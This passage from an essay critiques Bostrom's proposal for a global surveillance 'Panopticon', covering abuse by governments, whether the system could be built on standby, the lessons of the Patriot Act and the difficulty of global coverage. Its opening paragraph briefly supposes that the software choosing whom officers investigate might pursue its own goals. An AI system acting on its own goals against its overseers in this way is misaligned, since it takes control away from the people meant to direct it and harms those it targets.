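The state itself could also abuse a Panopticon. Governments have killed enormous numbers of their own citizens, and one with a Panopticon would face much less resistance. New leaders might lose interest in preventing catastrophe but keep the cameras. The Panopticon would also create an AI risk, because software would decide whom the officers investigate, and that software might pursue its own goals.

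### Is there time to wait?

A government could respond to these objections by building nothing now and reconsidering if a specific danger appears. Bostrom instead suggests building the surveillance system in advance and keeping it on standby, because a system of this quality "cannot be conjured up and made fully reliable overnight".

He adds that a well-intentioned project started in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by taking the place of a more dangerous one that a government would start in a crisis. In his scenario where nuclear bombs are easy to make, he expects that once bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

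He is right that nobody could build the Panopticon in a hurry. But AI may give more warning than the blog post he imagines, since private models have usually shown new abilities some months before public ones. If the people responsible had prepared, those months would be enough to fix a lot of software and tighten the screening of DNA orders, though far too short to build the Panopticon. Targeted defences also take time to set up, so the timing argument supports starting on them early at least as strongly as it supports starting on surveillance.

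A system on standby might not be reliable either. Its engineers could find out how often the software misjudged people only by trying it on a large number of them, which would mean watching those people before any emergency.

His point about crises has some historical support. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, only 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. But a ready-made system would not stop a frightened government from going further. It would also remove the delay of several years in which the public might calm down and object. Governments could prepare more safely by writing the emergency law in quiet times, with an expiry date and independent oversight, without installing the cameras.

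The timing is even harder because the system would have to be global. For a pathogen that one person could release, Bostrom says not even a single state could be allowed to stay out, including one whose constitution guarantees a right to privacy. If governments with nine tenths of the world's population built the Panopticon, about 810 of the 8,100 potential attackers would still live outside it. Those governments would risk tyranny and get little protection from the pathogen.

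Bostrom uses the Cold War to show how slowly states agree. Both superpowers lived in fear of annihilation, and getting rid of most nuclear weapons could have saved them more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. He takes this as a reason to start early, but it is also reason to doubt that a worldwide system would be complete by the time anyone needed it, however early governments started.
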